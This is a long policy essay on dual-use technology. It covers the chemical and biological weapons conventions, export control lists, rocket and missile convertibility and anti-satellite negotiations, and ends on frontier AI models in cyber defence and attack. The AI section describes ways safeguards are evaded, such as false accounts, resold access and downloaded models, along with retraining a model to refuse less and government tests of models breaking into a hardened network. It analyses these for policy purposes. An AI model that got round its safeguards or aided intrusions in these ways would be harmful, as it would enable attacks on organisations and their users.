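The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and is carried out by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), bans toxic chemicals according to the purpose for which someone holds them. This rule, called the general purpose criterion, allows waterworks to use chlorine. Under Article II, every toxic chemical and every precursor (a chemical used to make one) is a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities held are consistent with that purpose.

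A tank of chlorine at a waterworks is therefore lawful, but the chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if an army sets it aside for an attack. This is true even if nobody has built a munition, because the definition covers chemicals and munitions "together or separately." Outsiders can check the condition about types and quantities. A waterworks with a hundred times as much chlorine as it could use would have to explain the excess, and a paint factory could not justify any amount of sarin.

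The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the use of toxic chemicals for purposes such as industry, farming, research and medicine, and for protection against chemical weapons. Armies may also use toxic chemicals in ways that do not depend on their toxicity, such as for rocket fuel. The convention also permits their use in law enforcement, including riot control, so police may use tear gas on a crowd, but soldiers may not use the same gas as a method of warfare.

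Through the Australia Group, 42 countries and the European Union coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological goods. Three successive OPCW reports had confirmed the use of riot control agents against Ukraine on the battlefield, and the Australia Group (2026) condemned it. The group also expressed concern about the alleged use of chloropicrin, a choking agent that farmers use to fumigate soil.

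### Three schedules and the plants outside them

Because the general purpose criterion doesn't specify which sites to inspect, the convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, solely for verification. A chemical on none of these lists can still be a chemical weapon.

The schedules broadly run from the least to the most civilian use. The criteria in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* take into account whether industry produces a substance in large commercial quantities, along with its toxicity and its history as a weapon. Britain's figures, from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), show how the system works in one country:

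| Category | Examples | Peaceful use | UK organizations declaring in 2025 | OPCW inspections in the UK, 1997–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, sulfur mustard, ricin | Very little | 1 | 23 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Some, in modest quantities | 9 | 48 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, chloropicrin | Often large-scale | 0 | 8 |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Thousands of ordinary products | Large-scale | 66 | 93 |

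The rules are looser for Schedule 3 chemicals than for Schedule 1. A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and in Britain anyone who wants to make, keep or use them normally needs a license. For Schedule 3, a plant must declare its output if it makes more than 30 tonnes of a chemical in a year, and it can be inspected above 200 tonnes.

More than half of the British inspections in the table were at plants that make chemicals not listed on any schedule. The American *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* explain that the duty to declare these plants is meant to identify facilities that could produce warfare agents or their precursors. The usual threshold is 200 tonnes of organic chemicals a year, but it falls to 30 tonnes for a chemical that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which are common in the classic agents. The convention thus covers two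 levels of dual use, with schedules for materials and a separate category for facilities that could be converted.

Inspectors check chemical producers much less often than nuclear material. The OPCW visited three of Britain's 66 declared producers of unscheduled chemicals in 2025. At that rate, each producer would be inspected about once every 22 years on average, whereas the IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium monthly. The OPCW planned 200 inspections of permitted activities worldwide in each of 2024 and 2025, down from 241 per year before the pandemic.

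Vaynman and Volpe put chlorine in Schedule 3, but it is on none of the schedules. It contains no carbon, so it does not count as an organic chemical either, and a plant that makes only chlorine has nothing to declare. The general purpose criterion still applies, so using chlorine as a weapon is banned even though it is unlisted. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had attacked the town of Douma with chlorine in 2018.

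### How the chemical industry limited inspections

When negotiations began in 1980, Western governments insisted on mandatory inspections. The Soviet Union agreed in 1987, and the talks turned to the civilian industry, which had thousands of plants to check. According to Vaynman and Volpe, governments worried about trade secrets and about military sites unrelated to chemical weapons, such as those making special materials for other weapons systems.

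The solution was managed access, which lets inspectors enter a site but allows its owners to lock documents in a safe or cover sensitive equipment. Chemical companies helped write the procedures. Many of them were used to visits from safety and environmental regulators, and by the 1990s the industry was old enough that a competitor would have learned little from an inspector's notes. India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention has issued a guide for escort officers that makes protecting a plant's confidential information during a visit part of their job.

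Routine inspections also have a modest aim. According to UK government guidance (2016), they check that a site's declaration is accurate and that its activities match it, in the hope of deterring violations. A state that hides a program will leave it out of its declaration. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared an arsenal, which international teams then removed or destroyed. In May 2026, after the fall of the government that had made the declaration, the OPCW's director-general reported a significant discovery in Syria of undeclared munitions, chemicals and equipment.

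### Fermenters and seed cultures

Toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce, come under both the chemical and the biological treaty, as the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains. Ricin, from castor beans, is one example. Bacteria and viruses come under the biological treaty alone, and they are harder to control because they multiply.

Harris points out that the accounting that works for uranium is of little use for most biological agents, since someone can grow a large amount from a small seed stock. A thief could take a sample and grow more, and an inspector could still find every vial in its place. A culture is like a file of model weights in this respect. Most agents also occur in nature, in sick animals or soil, so a skilled person can sometimes get around controls on laboratory collections.

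Civilian and weapons facilities overlap just as much. A fermenter is a vessel for growing microorganisms under controlled conditions. Brewers use fermenters to make beer, drug companies use them to make vaccines, and a weapons program could use them to grow disease agents. Vaynman and Volpe quote the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who concluded that the capabilities for a biological weapons program are "virtually identical" to those of defensive programs and legitimate civilian businesses.

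The Soviet Union exploited this overlap in a secret program. Harris reports that at its peak the program had some 65,000 workers in dozens of facilities, many of which officially did pharmaceutical or other civilian research. Biopreparat, the nominally civilian side of the program, was developing human pathogens that could resist antibiotics and vaccines. Western governments learned how large the program was only when some of its scientists defected in the late 1980s.

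Shared equipment makes only some of the steps toward a weapon easier. Harris wrote in *Concluding Observations* (2016) that new or modified pathogens were becoming cheaper and easier to create, but that producing a weapons-grade agent and spreading it effectively was still much harder than most people believed.

### The mousepox paper

In February 2001 the *Journal of Virology* published an experiment by Australian researchers who were developing a contraceptive to control mice without pesticides. They unexpectedly produced a lethal form of mousepox. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and Harris explains that the experiment showed how someone might construct a new and highly virulent pathogen.

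The overlap here is at the level of knowledge, because the hazard lay in the published result, which any virologist could read. A weapon maker would still have needed a different virus, a laboratory, skilled staff and a means of delivery, so turning the result into a weapon would have taken a long time. Guarding the researchers' own samples would not have made it take longer.

Harris thinks few people besides specialists might have noticed the mousepox paper if it had appeared in another year. Seven months after it was published, the September 11 attacks took place, and letters containing anthrax spores then killed five people in the United States. A contributor to *Limits of Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says that "dual use" referred only to civilian and military uses before 2001, and traces its other sense, beneficial or harmful use, to the mousepox experiment.

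Export controls barely cover shared knowledge. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) covers technical know-how as well as machines, but exempts basic scientific research and anything already in the public domain. Publishing a result therefore removes it from control, so any restriction has to come before publication. Harris notes that Israel and Denmark require prior approval for some kinds of biological research, and that the journals of the American Society for Microbiology screen manuscripts for security concerns.

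Screening is hard to sustain when scientists object. In 2011 a US advisory board recommended withholding key details of two studies in which researchers made bird flu transmissible between mammals. The board reversed its recommendation the next year, after the researchers revised their papers.

### Why the biological treaty has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. Like the later chemical treaty, it defines what is banned by purpose. Article I commits members never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. Members also give up weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Because the article names no organisms, it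 also covers those discovered or created since 1972, as members have reaffirmed at each review conference.

But the convention has no agency like the OPCW and no routine inspections. Vaynman and Volpe explain that the negotiators deliberately left out verification because it would have required visits that the Soviet Union was expected to refuse. The United States had already decided to give up its own biological weapons, in which it saw little military value. It seriously misjudged the Soviet Union, assuming that it had little reason to cheat. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that no treaty at all might have been better than one with such compliance problems. That seems too harsh, because the American decision to disarm came before the treaty and did not depend on it.

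The members tried again in the 1990s, after the Soviet program became known and UN inspectors confirmed one in Iraq. According to Harris, the European Union and moderate nonaligned countries favored declarations and inspections in the negotiations. China and a more radical nonaligned group wanted technical assistance and an end to export controls, while Russia tried to narrow what the convention prohibited. Within the US government, the White House supported binding transparency measures, but the departments wanted to shield biodefense work and the biotechnology and drug industries, both of which opposed on-site inspections. In July 2001 the new Bush administration, whose officials disliked arms control and especially this protocol, rejected the draft.

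One American argument was that the equipment had spread so widely that no acceptable inspection system could detect cheating. This argument has some merit, because a chemical inspector can compare tonnes of product with a plant's records, but no comparable figure exists for an organism that can regrow from a vial. Still, the chemical industry was also spread over thousands of sites, and governments reached a compromise there.

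Vaynman and Volpe give chemical and biological technology the same grades (low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration), so the grades alone cannot explain why only one treaty has inspectors. They attribute the difference to companies' secrets: biotechnology companies had new discoveries to protect, while chemical companies had few secrets left. This explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it by looking at how each negotiation had gone, and Soviet secrecy in 1972 and American politics in 2001 may have mattered just as much. The question of verification is still open. In June 2026 the Australia Group was encouraging progress in a working group, set up in 2022, that covers compliance and verification, among other subjects.

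### The Australia Group's lists

Without inspectors, governments rely heavily on controlling exports. The Australia Group began in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Its members agree on common lists, but each decides which exports to license. Harris's figures for 1992 and 2016 can be compared with three current lists: the equipment list and the Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) and *List of Plant Pathogens for Export Control* (2022).

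| Entries on the control lists | 1992 | Early 2016 | Current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and animal pathogens | 53 | 90 | 81 |
| Toxins | 10 | 19 | 22 |
| Plant pathogens | – | 18 | 18 |
| All agents | 63 | 127 | 121 |
| Categories of equipment | 7 | 9 | 11 |

In 2016 Harris described the lists as covering more than 125 agents and nine categories of equipment. The number of agents has since fallen slightly, but this is poor evidence that the danger has shrunk, because a single entry can cover a whole genus, such as the Ebola viruses, and the group sometimes merges or deletes entries. The lists also cover genetic material from the named organisms, so one entry can apply to many modified ones. The equipment list has grown by two categories, which may be more informative. The last two on the current list are machines for synthesizing nucleic acids and peptides, which reflects the shift from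 collecting organisms to building them.

According to Harris, governments can hope to control biology less than nuclear technology, which relies on a few key materials and facilities, but more than information technology.

### Whether anthrax has a good use

Forge, who proposed defining dual use by risk and threat, leaves dangerous pathogens out of the category. He compares anthrax, smallpox and nerve agents like sarin to the nuclear waste in a dirty bomb. All are hazardous and need guarding, and in his view none has a "good" use. He concedes that researchers might learn something useful from working on them, but a substance whose only real use is to cause harm lacks the second use that would make it dual use.

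The smallpox virus has little peaceful use outside research, because the disease no longer exists in nature and the vaccine is based on a different virus. The last known stocks are in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, and governments have argued for decades about whether research still justifies keeping them.

Other items on the control lists are hard to classify. Yellow fever virus is listed, but the standard vaccine is a weakened form of it. Botulinum toxin is among the most poisonous substances known, yet doctors inject tiny doses to treat muscle spasms and smooth wrinkles. The Australia Group exempts approved medical products made from the toxin, and vaccines in general. The chemicals Forge mentions raise the same difficulty. In 2025 the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero licensed 11 British organizations to hold Schedule 1 chemicals for medical, pharmaceutical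 or research purposes. A nitrogen mustard from that schedule was one of the first cancer drugs.

Defensive research is harder to classify, because laboratories keep live anthrax bacteria to test vaccines and antibiotics against them. Forge could reply that the research is dual use and the bacteria are not, since his scheme treats research and physical things separately. He also says that natural organisms matter for his purposes only when someone has prepared them for a specific end. On that view, a vaccine maker's culture and a weapon maker's powder would be different artefacts. This answer preserves his definition but creates a problem, because the vaccine maker's culture now has a good use and could still become seed stock for the weapon maker.

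The classification also affects what rule makes sense. If pathogens had no good use, governments could ban their possession and would not need the wording in Article I about justified types and quantities. Forge is right that these materials need strict guarding however they are classified. But medical work requires some of them, and a total ban would stop that work.

### Judging purpose from evidence

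A rule based on purpose can cover weapons that nobody has thought of yet. *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Sam Weiss Evans, *Issues in Science and Technology*, 2022) recounts how researchers at a US drug company took software that normally helped them avoid toxic molecules and set it to look for them instead. In under six hours, it generated 40,000 likely lethal candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many new molecules predicted to be more potent than known agents. Nobody had made the new molecules, and a list of known substances would not include them. The Chemical Weapons Convention would still prohibit making any of them, in any quantity, for use as a weapon.

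Enforcement is difficult because inspectors cannot measure intentions. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the quantities match the orders, whether the records are complete, and whether a supposed vaccine plant produces any vaccine. This works best when a weapons program needs much more of a substance than its claimed civilian use would require. It works badly for organisms, since a small culture is normal in a research laboratory and is also enough to start production. Defensive work makes the judgment harder, because testing a vaccine or a gas mask may require the agent itself.

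A government can also change its plans for a material before inspectors return. It can honestly keep chlorine for its waterworks this year and decide to use it in a war next year, even though all the earlier inspection reports were correct. The work still needed to turn fissile material into a weapon gives other countries some warning, but with chlorine the warning has to come from signs that an army is preparing to use it.

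Research raises a different problem, since the person who misuses a finding is often not the person who made it. Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, argues that focusing on researchers' intentions overlooks the harms that arise as their work circulates and others repurpose it. Evans similarly wants security considered from the design stage of research, and regards lists of known pathogens as essential but of very limited use against new threats. The Australian team was trying to reduce mouse numbers, and its experiment had the kind of peaceful justification that Article I requires.

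## Rockets and spacecraft

Civilian and military users could share finished products decades before DeepSeek-R1. In the late 1950s, the same type of rocket could carry a satellite or a nuclear warhead. Over the next two decades, this overlap shrank for rockets but grew for spacecraft.

### One rocket for satellites and warheads

Soviet engineers built the R-7 as an intercontinental ballistic missile, which carries a warhead to another continent. It made its first successful long-range flight in August 1957, and on 4 October a modified R-7 launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American launchers also came from missiles. Vaynman and Volpe note that modified Atlas missiles lifted early Mercury space capsules, and that the Thor missile began a family of launchers whose last member, the Delta II, retired in 2018.

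The R-7 had serious faults as a weapon. It burned liquid oxygen, which boils away, so crews could not keep it fueled. Preparing it took hours, and its large launch pad was easy for an enemy to find and destroy. The Soviet Union deployed only a handful as missiles and withdrew them within about a decade. These faults hardly matter for a satellite launch on a planned date, and the R-7's descendants, the Soyuz rockets, still carry crews into orbit.

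### Comparing the parts

A launcher and a missile fly in much the same way for the first few minutes. Both burn their engines, drop empty stages and steer toward a planned speed and direction. The launcher's payload then stays in orbit, while the missile's warhead falls back through the atmosphere onto its target.

| Part | Space launcher | Long-range missile |
|---|---|---|
| Engines and stages | Mostly liquid fuel, which crews load at the pad | Same principles, but often solid fuel, which stays in the rocket |
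| Guidance | Steers to a planned orbit | Needs finer control of speed and direction |
| Payload | Satellite or crew capsule | One or more warheads, sometimes with decoys |
| Re-entry vehicle | Only for payloads that return to Earth | Always |
| Basing | Well-known site with towers and fuel tanks | Silo, submarine or mobile launcher |
| Preparation | Days, often with a wait for good weather | Short notice, in most weather |

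The speeds are close too. Ignoring air resistance and the Earth's rotation, the lowest speed that will carry a warhead a given distance is

v = 7.9 km/s × √(2s / (1 + s)), where s = sin(distance / 12,742 km)

Here 7.9 km/s is the speed of an imaginary orbit at ground level, 12,742 kilometers is the Earth's diameter, and the angle is in radians. A missile must reach 1.7 km/s to travel 300 kilometers, 6.1 km/s to travel 5,500 kilometers, the usual minimum range for an ICBM, and 7.2 km/s to travel 10,000 kilometers. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 km/s, so a rocket that can put a one-tonne satellite into orbit has enough power to send a one-tonne warhead to another continent.

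A space launcher converted into a missile can keep its engines and stages, which are among the hardest parts to develop, but its guidance would need more work and its warhead would need a re-entry vehicle. On a 10,000-kilometer flight, an error of one meter per second when the engines stop moves the point of impact by about six kilometers. The same error shifts one side of a satellite's orbit by three or four kilometers, which the satellite can usually correct with its own thrusters. The re-entry vehicle has to protect the warhead from intense heat without throwing it off course. A country that brings astronauts home learns part of how to do this, and Vaynman and Volpe observe that early crew capsules drew heavily on missile designs.

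### Why export controls list launchers with missiles

The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal arrangement, begun in 1987, among governments that want to limit the spread of missiles. Its strictest rules apply to "Category I," which includes rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms (roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead) at least 300 kilometers. The regime puts space launchers in this category along with ballistic missiles because it considers their technology "virtually identical." The category also covers rocket stages, engines, guidance systems, re-entry vehicles and the factories that make complete rockets.

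A training slide, NASA's *MTCR Scope*, sums up the test as "capability regardless of name/kind." Under an older text of the rules, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, any system containing a Category I item is itself Category I, unless the item cannot be separated, removed or duplicated. An exporter therefore cannot avoid the strict rules by selling a controlled engine inside a larger machine.

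The general purpose criterion for chemical weapons depends on why someone holds a substance, whereas purpose has only some influence on missile exports. Under the MTCR guidelines, governments should apply a strong presumption of denial if they judge that a buyer wants a rocket to deliver weapons of mass destruction. The regime is also not meant, under the guidelines, to impede national space programs, as long as these "could not contribute" to delivering such weapons. Read literally, this condition would exclude nearly every launcher program, because space launchers and missiles use such similar technology. In practice, each government decides case by case, and the regime has no inspectors to check what the buyer does later.

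### Silos and open pads

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of missiles, bombers and missile defenses. American satellites had already located the main Soviet space facilities, but according to a 1962 intelligence estimate, the Soviet space and missile programs used the same boosters and launch sites. A freeze on missiles alone would have let either country stockpile "space" boosters and convert them later. The American plan therefore covered civilian rockets too. Both countries would declare their booster factories, announce every launch, explain what each booster was for and let inspectors examine it before launch.

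The Soviet Union refused the American proposal. Vaynman and Volpe blame the failure largely on the difficulty of telling the two kinds of rocket apart, but they also found that some American officials doubted the proposal. According to one internal document, inspecting re-entry vehicles might reveal secrets about American warheads. Concern about disclosure was therefore a problem even for a technology that Vaynman and Volpe grade low on integration.

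Over the following years, missiles became much easier to tell apart from civilian rockets. The armed forces wanted missiles that could survive an attack and launch at short notice, so they put them in hardened underground silos and later on mobile launchers. Civilian rockets grew larger to lift heavier payloads and still stood on open pads among towers and fuel tanks. By 1971, American intelligence could easily distinguish Soviet space launchers from ICBMs. Vaynman and Volpe report that the United States stopped demanding inspections in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced limits on missiles in 1972 and 1979. Later treaties added inspections of military sites, but none required access to civilian rocket factories or launches.

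Other scholars give more credit to improvements in reconnaissance satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reasonably reply that the United States could already see the main Soviet launch sites in 1962 and still could not classify the rockets. But silos only help a government that can photograph and count them reliably, so the treaties probably needed both silos and better satellites.

The rockets themselves remained convertible. After the Cold War, Russia launched commercial satellites on R-36 missiles from converted silos, adding new support equipment above ground. Countries have turned launchers into missiles much less often, though India and Israel used solid-fuel motors from their space programs in long-range missiles.

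The difference in basing could also disappear. Iran launched a satellite from a mobile launcher in 2020, and China has also launched satellites this way. In 2022 Iran tested a solid-fuel satellite rocket. Vaynman and Volpe add that Iran's main launchers seem poorly suited to carrying weapons, and that observers have so far been able to tell civilian launches from military ones. The commercial market may make them harder to tell apart. *NewSpace and the Commercialization of the Space Industry* (2022), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, explains that smaller satellites have created demand for small launchers, many of which may resemble ballistic missiles more closely than earlier launchers did. A state could buy the technology from a commercial supplier, hide a missile program behind a space company, or build launchers to keep the option of making missiles later.

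### Spacecraft that can repair or disable a satellite

Early satellites were easier to classify than the rockets that launched them. Many spy satellites flew over the poles so that the Earth's rotation would bring a new strip of ground beneath them on each pass. In 1969 an American intelligence analyst showed that an informed reader could usually identify a Soviet spacecraft's type from public information about its orbit and equipment. A weather satellite had a fixed orbit and few functions, so its owner could not readily turn it into a weapon.

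The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, has no provisions for verification. American officials thought their own intelligence would detect any violation that mattered. They also saw little reason for either side to cheat, since missiles could deliver nuclear warheads more cheaply and effectively.

In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union began operating space stations, and spacecraft that could maneuver and dock became more common. To repair or refuel a satellite, a servicing craft matches the satellite's orbit, approaches slowly and takes hold of it. The same craft could be put to military use by bending a satellite's antenna, covering its solar panel or pushing it off course, and this might require only different commands.

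The US Space Shuttle had a large cargo bay and a robot arm. A newspaper report from June 1978, in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, predicted that the Shuttle could capture satellites intact, let American experts study them, and then put them back. Some Soviet analysts feared that the Shuttle could drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow.

### The anti-satellite talks

American and Soviet delegations met in Helsinki in June 1978 to discuss limits on anti-satellite weapons, and held two more rounds in Bern and Vienna the next year. The Soviet Union already had a dedicated system for attacking satellites. It repeatedly asked for the Shuttle, which had not yet flown, to count as an anti-satellite system too. The Americans refused, insisting that it would never be used against satellites, but they had trouble finding a way for the Soviets to verify this. The Americans in turn suspected that Soviet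 satellites might conceal weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that these disputes stalled the talks well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. In the US State Department's *Preface* to its arms control records from the Carter years, the historian Chris Tudda also names technical definitions and the Shuttle as obstacles. But the records also contain disagreements that had little to do with dual use. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, Cyrus Vance reported around March 1979 that the Soviets were especially concerned about whose satellites a treaty would protect. They feared that the United States might claim protection for a satellite that really served China. They also wanted to know whether the treaty would cover "illegal" satellites, such as those broadcasting directly into other countries.

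In Vienna, the delegations discussed a ban on damaging, destroying or changing the path of the other side's satellites. Such a ban would have allowed a repair craft to exist as long as its owner did not use it in these ways. In *Telegram From the Embassy in Austria*, the chief American negotiator, Buchheim (1979), described a dispute over exceptions with his Soviet counterpart, Oleg Khlestov, who wanted the right to attack a satellite that was committing a "hostile act." Khlestov argued that a country might have only minutes or hours to respond, whereas withdrawing from the treaty would take weeks or months. Buchheim answered that an exception would allow either side to commit the banned acts whenever it judged the other's conduct hostile.

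Two weeks later, the Americans told the Soviet ambassador that the talks were making progress and that work had begun on a joint draft, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. So although the Shuttle was an obstacle, it did not rule out every kind of agreement.

The Soviet Union proposed a treaty banning all weapons in space in August 1981, four months after the Shuttle's first flight. In a memo to the White House national security adviser, *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, Stearman (1981) agreed with State Department analysts that the flight may have prompted the proposal.

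In March 1984, the Reagan administration sent Congress a report setting out its objections to a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons. The administration warned that a country could use routine docking as cover for developing spacecraft that would explode beside a satellite or move into its path. It considered a ban impossible to verify because some systems built for other missions could attack satellites. Inspections might help, but giving Soviet inspectors access to American space systems could create "an unacceptable risk" of exposing secret information and could interfere with civilian uses of space. Armed forces by then relied on satellites for intelligence, navigation and targeting, so an inspector looking for a weapon could also learn a great deal about these other military uses.

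In the covering letter, which the Reagan Library (1984) has published, Reagan cited another concern besides verification, the threat from Soviet satellites that could find targets for Soviet forces. A country that wants to be able to destroy such satellites has a reason to avoid a ban even if it could verify one perfectly. The United States successfully tested an anti-satellite weapon the next year. Less than two weeks after Reagan sent the report, a Shuttle crew captured a damaged scientific satellite, repaired it and released it. New talks later in the decade also failed.

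### Close approaches in orbit

Governments still disagree about spacecraft that approach others. A British-led demonstration called RemoveDEBRIS, launched in 2018, tested a net and a small harpoon for catching space junk, and either could also damage a working satellite. In March 2025 General Michael Guetlein of the US Space Force said that five Chinese objects had maneuvered around one another in coordination, which he called "dogfighting in space." China describes some similar work as satellite servicing. It launched Shijian-25 that January to test refueling, and by summer the craft had apparently docked with another Chinese satellite while two American surveillance satellites monitored them from nearby.

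The movements of a craft like Shijian-25 provide some evidence of whether its owner will refuel satellites or disable them, which the craft's design cannot show. In 2020 an American servicing craft docked with an aging communications satellite to keep it working, under a contract with the satellite's owner, Intelsat. The same approach to a foreign missile-warning satellite, without notice or permission, would look like preparation for an attack.

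Governments could agree on minimum distances and advance notice, which they could check with radar and telescopes without opening anyone's spacecraft. The SALT agreements contained a rule about conduct that barred each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to verify the treaty, although both could still build weapons capable of doing so. But rules about conduct in orbit would give less warning than the difference between silos and pads, because a field of missile silos takes years to build, while a servicing craft already near a satellite can reach it within hours.

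## One AI model in civilian, military and criminal use

The owner of a satellite-servicing craft could switch it from repair to sabotage by sending different commands. A user can redirect a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its time) just as easily, and the model has far more uses. A bank can use it to search its own software for weaknesses, and a thief can use the same model to search for a way into the bank. But "the same model" can mean the same file of weights or the same product, and a developer can change the product without changing the weights.

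### Weights and product

A model's weights do nothing until a computer runs them, and most customers never handle them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and keeps the weights private. Customers could use the model in ChatGPT Work, in the coding tool Codex, or through an API, which lets other software send requests to it (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). By contrast, a hospital that downloads DeepSeek-R1 has the weights and can build its own product around them.

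A deployed product consists of the weights and at least four other things. The table compares a company testing its own network with a criminal attacking it.

| Part | What it does | Company testing its own network | Criminal attacking the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine what the model is able to do | Standard version | Standard version, or one retrained to refuse less |
| Instructions | Set the task | Find weaknesses and report them | Find a way in and copy the customer files |
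| Tools | Let the model act, for example by typing commands on a computer | Scanners and a command line | The same, plus somewhere to send stolen data |
| Model safeguards | Refuse, filter or flag requests | Switched on, or loosened for approved staff | Evaded, or largely absent from a downloaded model |
| Access terms | Set who may use the model and for what | An ordinary contract | A false account, resold access or a downloaded model |

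A criminal with a paid account can therefore convert the model to criminal use by writing different instructions and getting around the safeguards on the model. If someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the only remaining safeguards are the refusals trained into its weights.

Those refusals can matter more than the filters. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that the company removes the filters for some approved security workers because the filters also block legitimate defensive work. Without them, its GPT-5.6 Sol model still refused some requests, such as trying to break into systems in live use, so OpenAI trained a variant, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, removing the filters alone raised the share of sensitive requests completed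 in one test set from 1.5 to 2.0 percent, while also retraining the model raised it to 95 percent. Some of the larger increase may reflect greater skill, since OpenAI also trained the variant to do certain tasks better.

A defender's model and the public's model may therefore be slightly different files. Retraining of this kind usually takes a tiny fraction of the compute used for the original training, so the two files are much more alike than a reactor and a warhead.

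### Finding a software flaw

Suppose that a program for viewing pictures sets aside some memory for each one and trusts the size stated in the file. If a file states a small size but contains a large picture, the extra data spill into the neighboring memory. Someone who chooses those data carefully may be able to make the computer run commands of their own. A defender and an attacker who want to find such a flaw start in the same way:

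1. They get a copy of the program, with its source code if possible.
2. They search it for places where it relies on something it has not checked.
3. They confirm the flaw by building a file that makes the program crash.

The defender then tells the program's maintainers, who write a fix, test it and send it to users. The attacker turns the crash into an exploit, which is code that reliably uses the flaw to take control, then chooses victims, gets the file onto their computers, and steals or damages what is there.

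In practice, defenders and attackers often do the same work up to and including building a working exploit. Maintainers receive many crash reports, and a working exploit is the best proof that a crash is dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of GPT-6 Astra on 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model also found two flaws that were not publicly known and used them in a chain of exploits. OpenAI began reporting both to the maintainers. An attacker could have done the same work up to that point and then kept the flaws secret. Fixes can also help attackers, because they show where the flaw was and some users take months to install them.

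AI has sped up repairs considerably. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. But defenders also have to install fixes safely. An attacker whose exploit fails can try again, while a hospital that installs a faulty patch may lose the use of its computers. In September, Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers were then issuing patches at record rates and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

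*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late November the NCSC had seen attackers using software that lets a model plan and carry out an intrusion. Its developers wrote it for "red teaming," in which an organization has friendly experts attack its systems to find weak points. The attackers combined it with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. One such program, Artex, was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The NCSC added that none of the exploited weaknesses were new. AI made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, but most were noisy enough for defenders to detect easily.

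### The AI Security Institute's hardest network

Those attackers mostly used cheap models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested what the best models could do with their cyber safeguards off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

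*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for office work, network management and research. Administrators had a dedicated workstation, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and security software ran on the machines. Each model started with a computer connected to the network but no network account. Its goal was to recover a scrambled form of the chief administrator's password for the research section, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. AISI gave the models no help beyond this objective.

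*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test network. Both Astra models devised experiments to test their ideas about the network and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations.

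The conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards and had no active defenders. Automatic security software was running, but no person or AI system responded to its alarms. A misconfigured router also let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well on simulated machines, and the software lacked the latest security updates.

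The absence of defenders probably matters most, since a security team would have had most of a day to notice a typical run. Because of the router error, the test also provides little evidence about the first stage of a break-in from the internet, though real attackers often get past that stage with a stolen password. In other ways, the test was harder than many real attacks would be. Most company networks contain old equipment, forgotten accounts and careless users, and Zero Energy had none of these. AISI also expects that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

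### The same models on public sale

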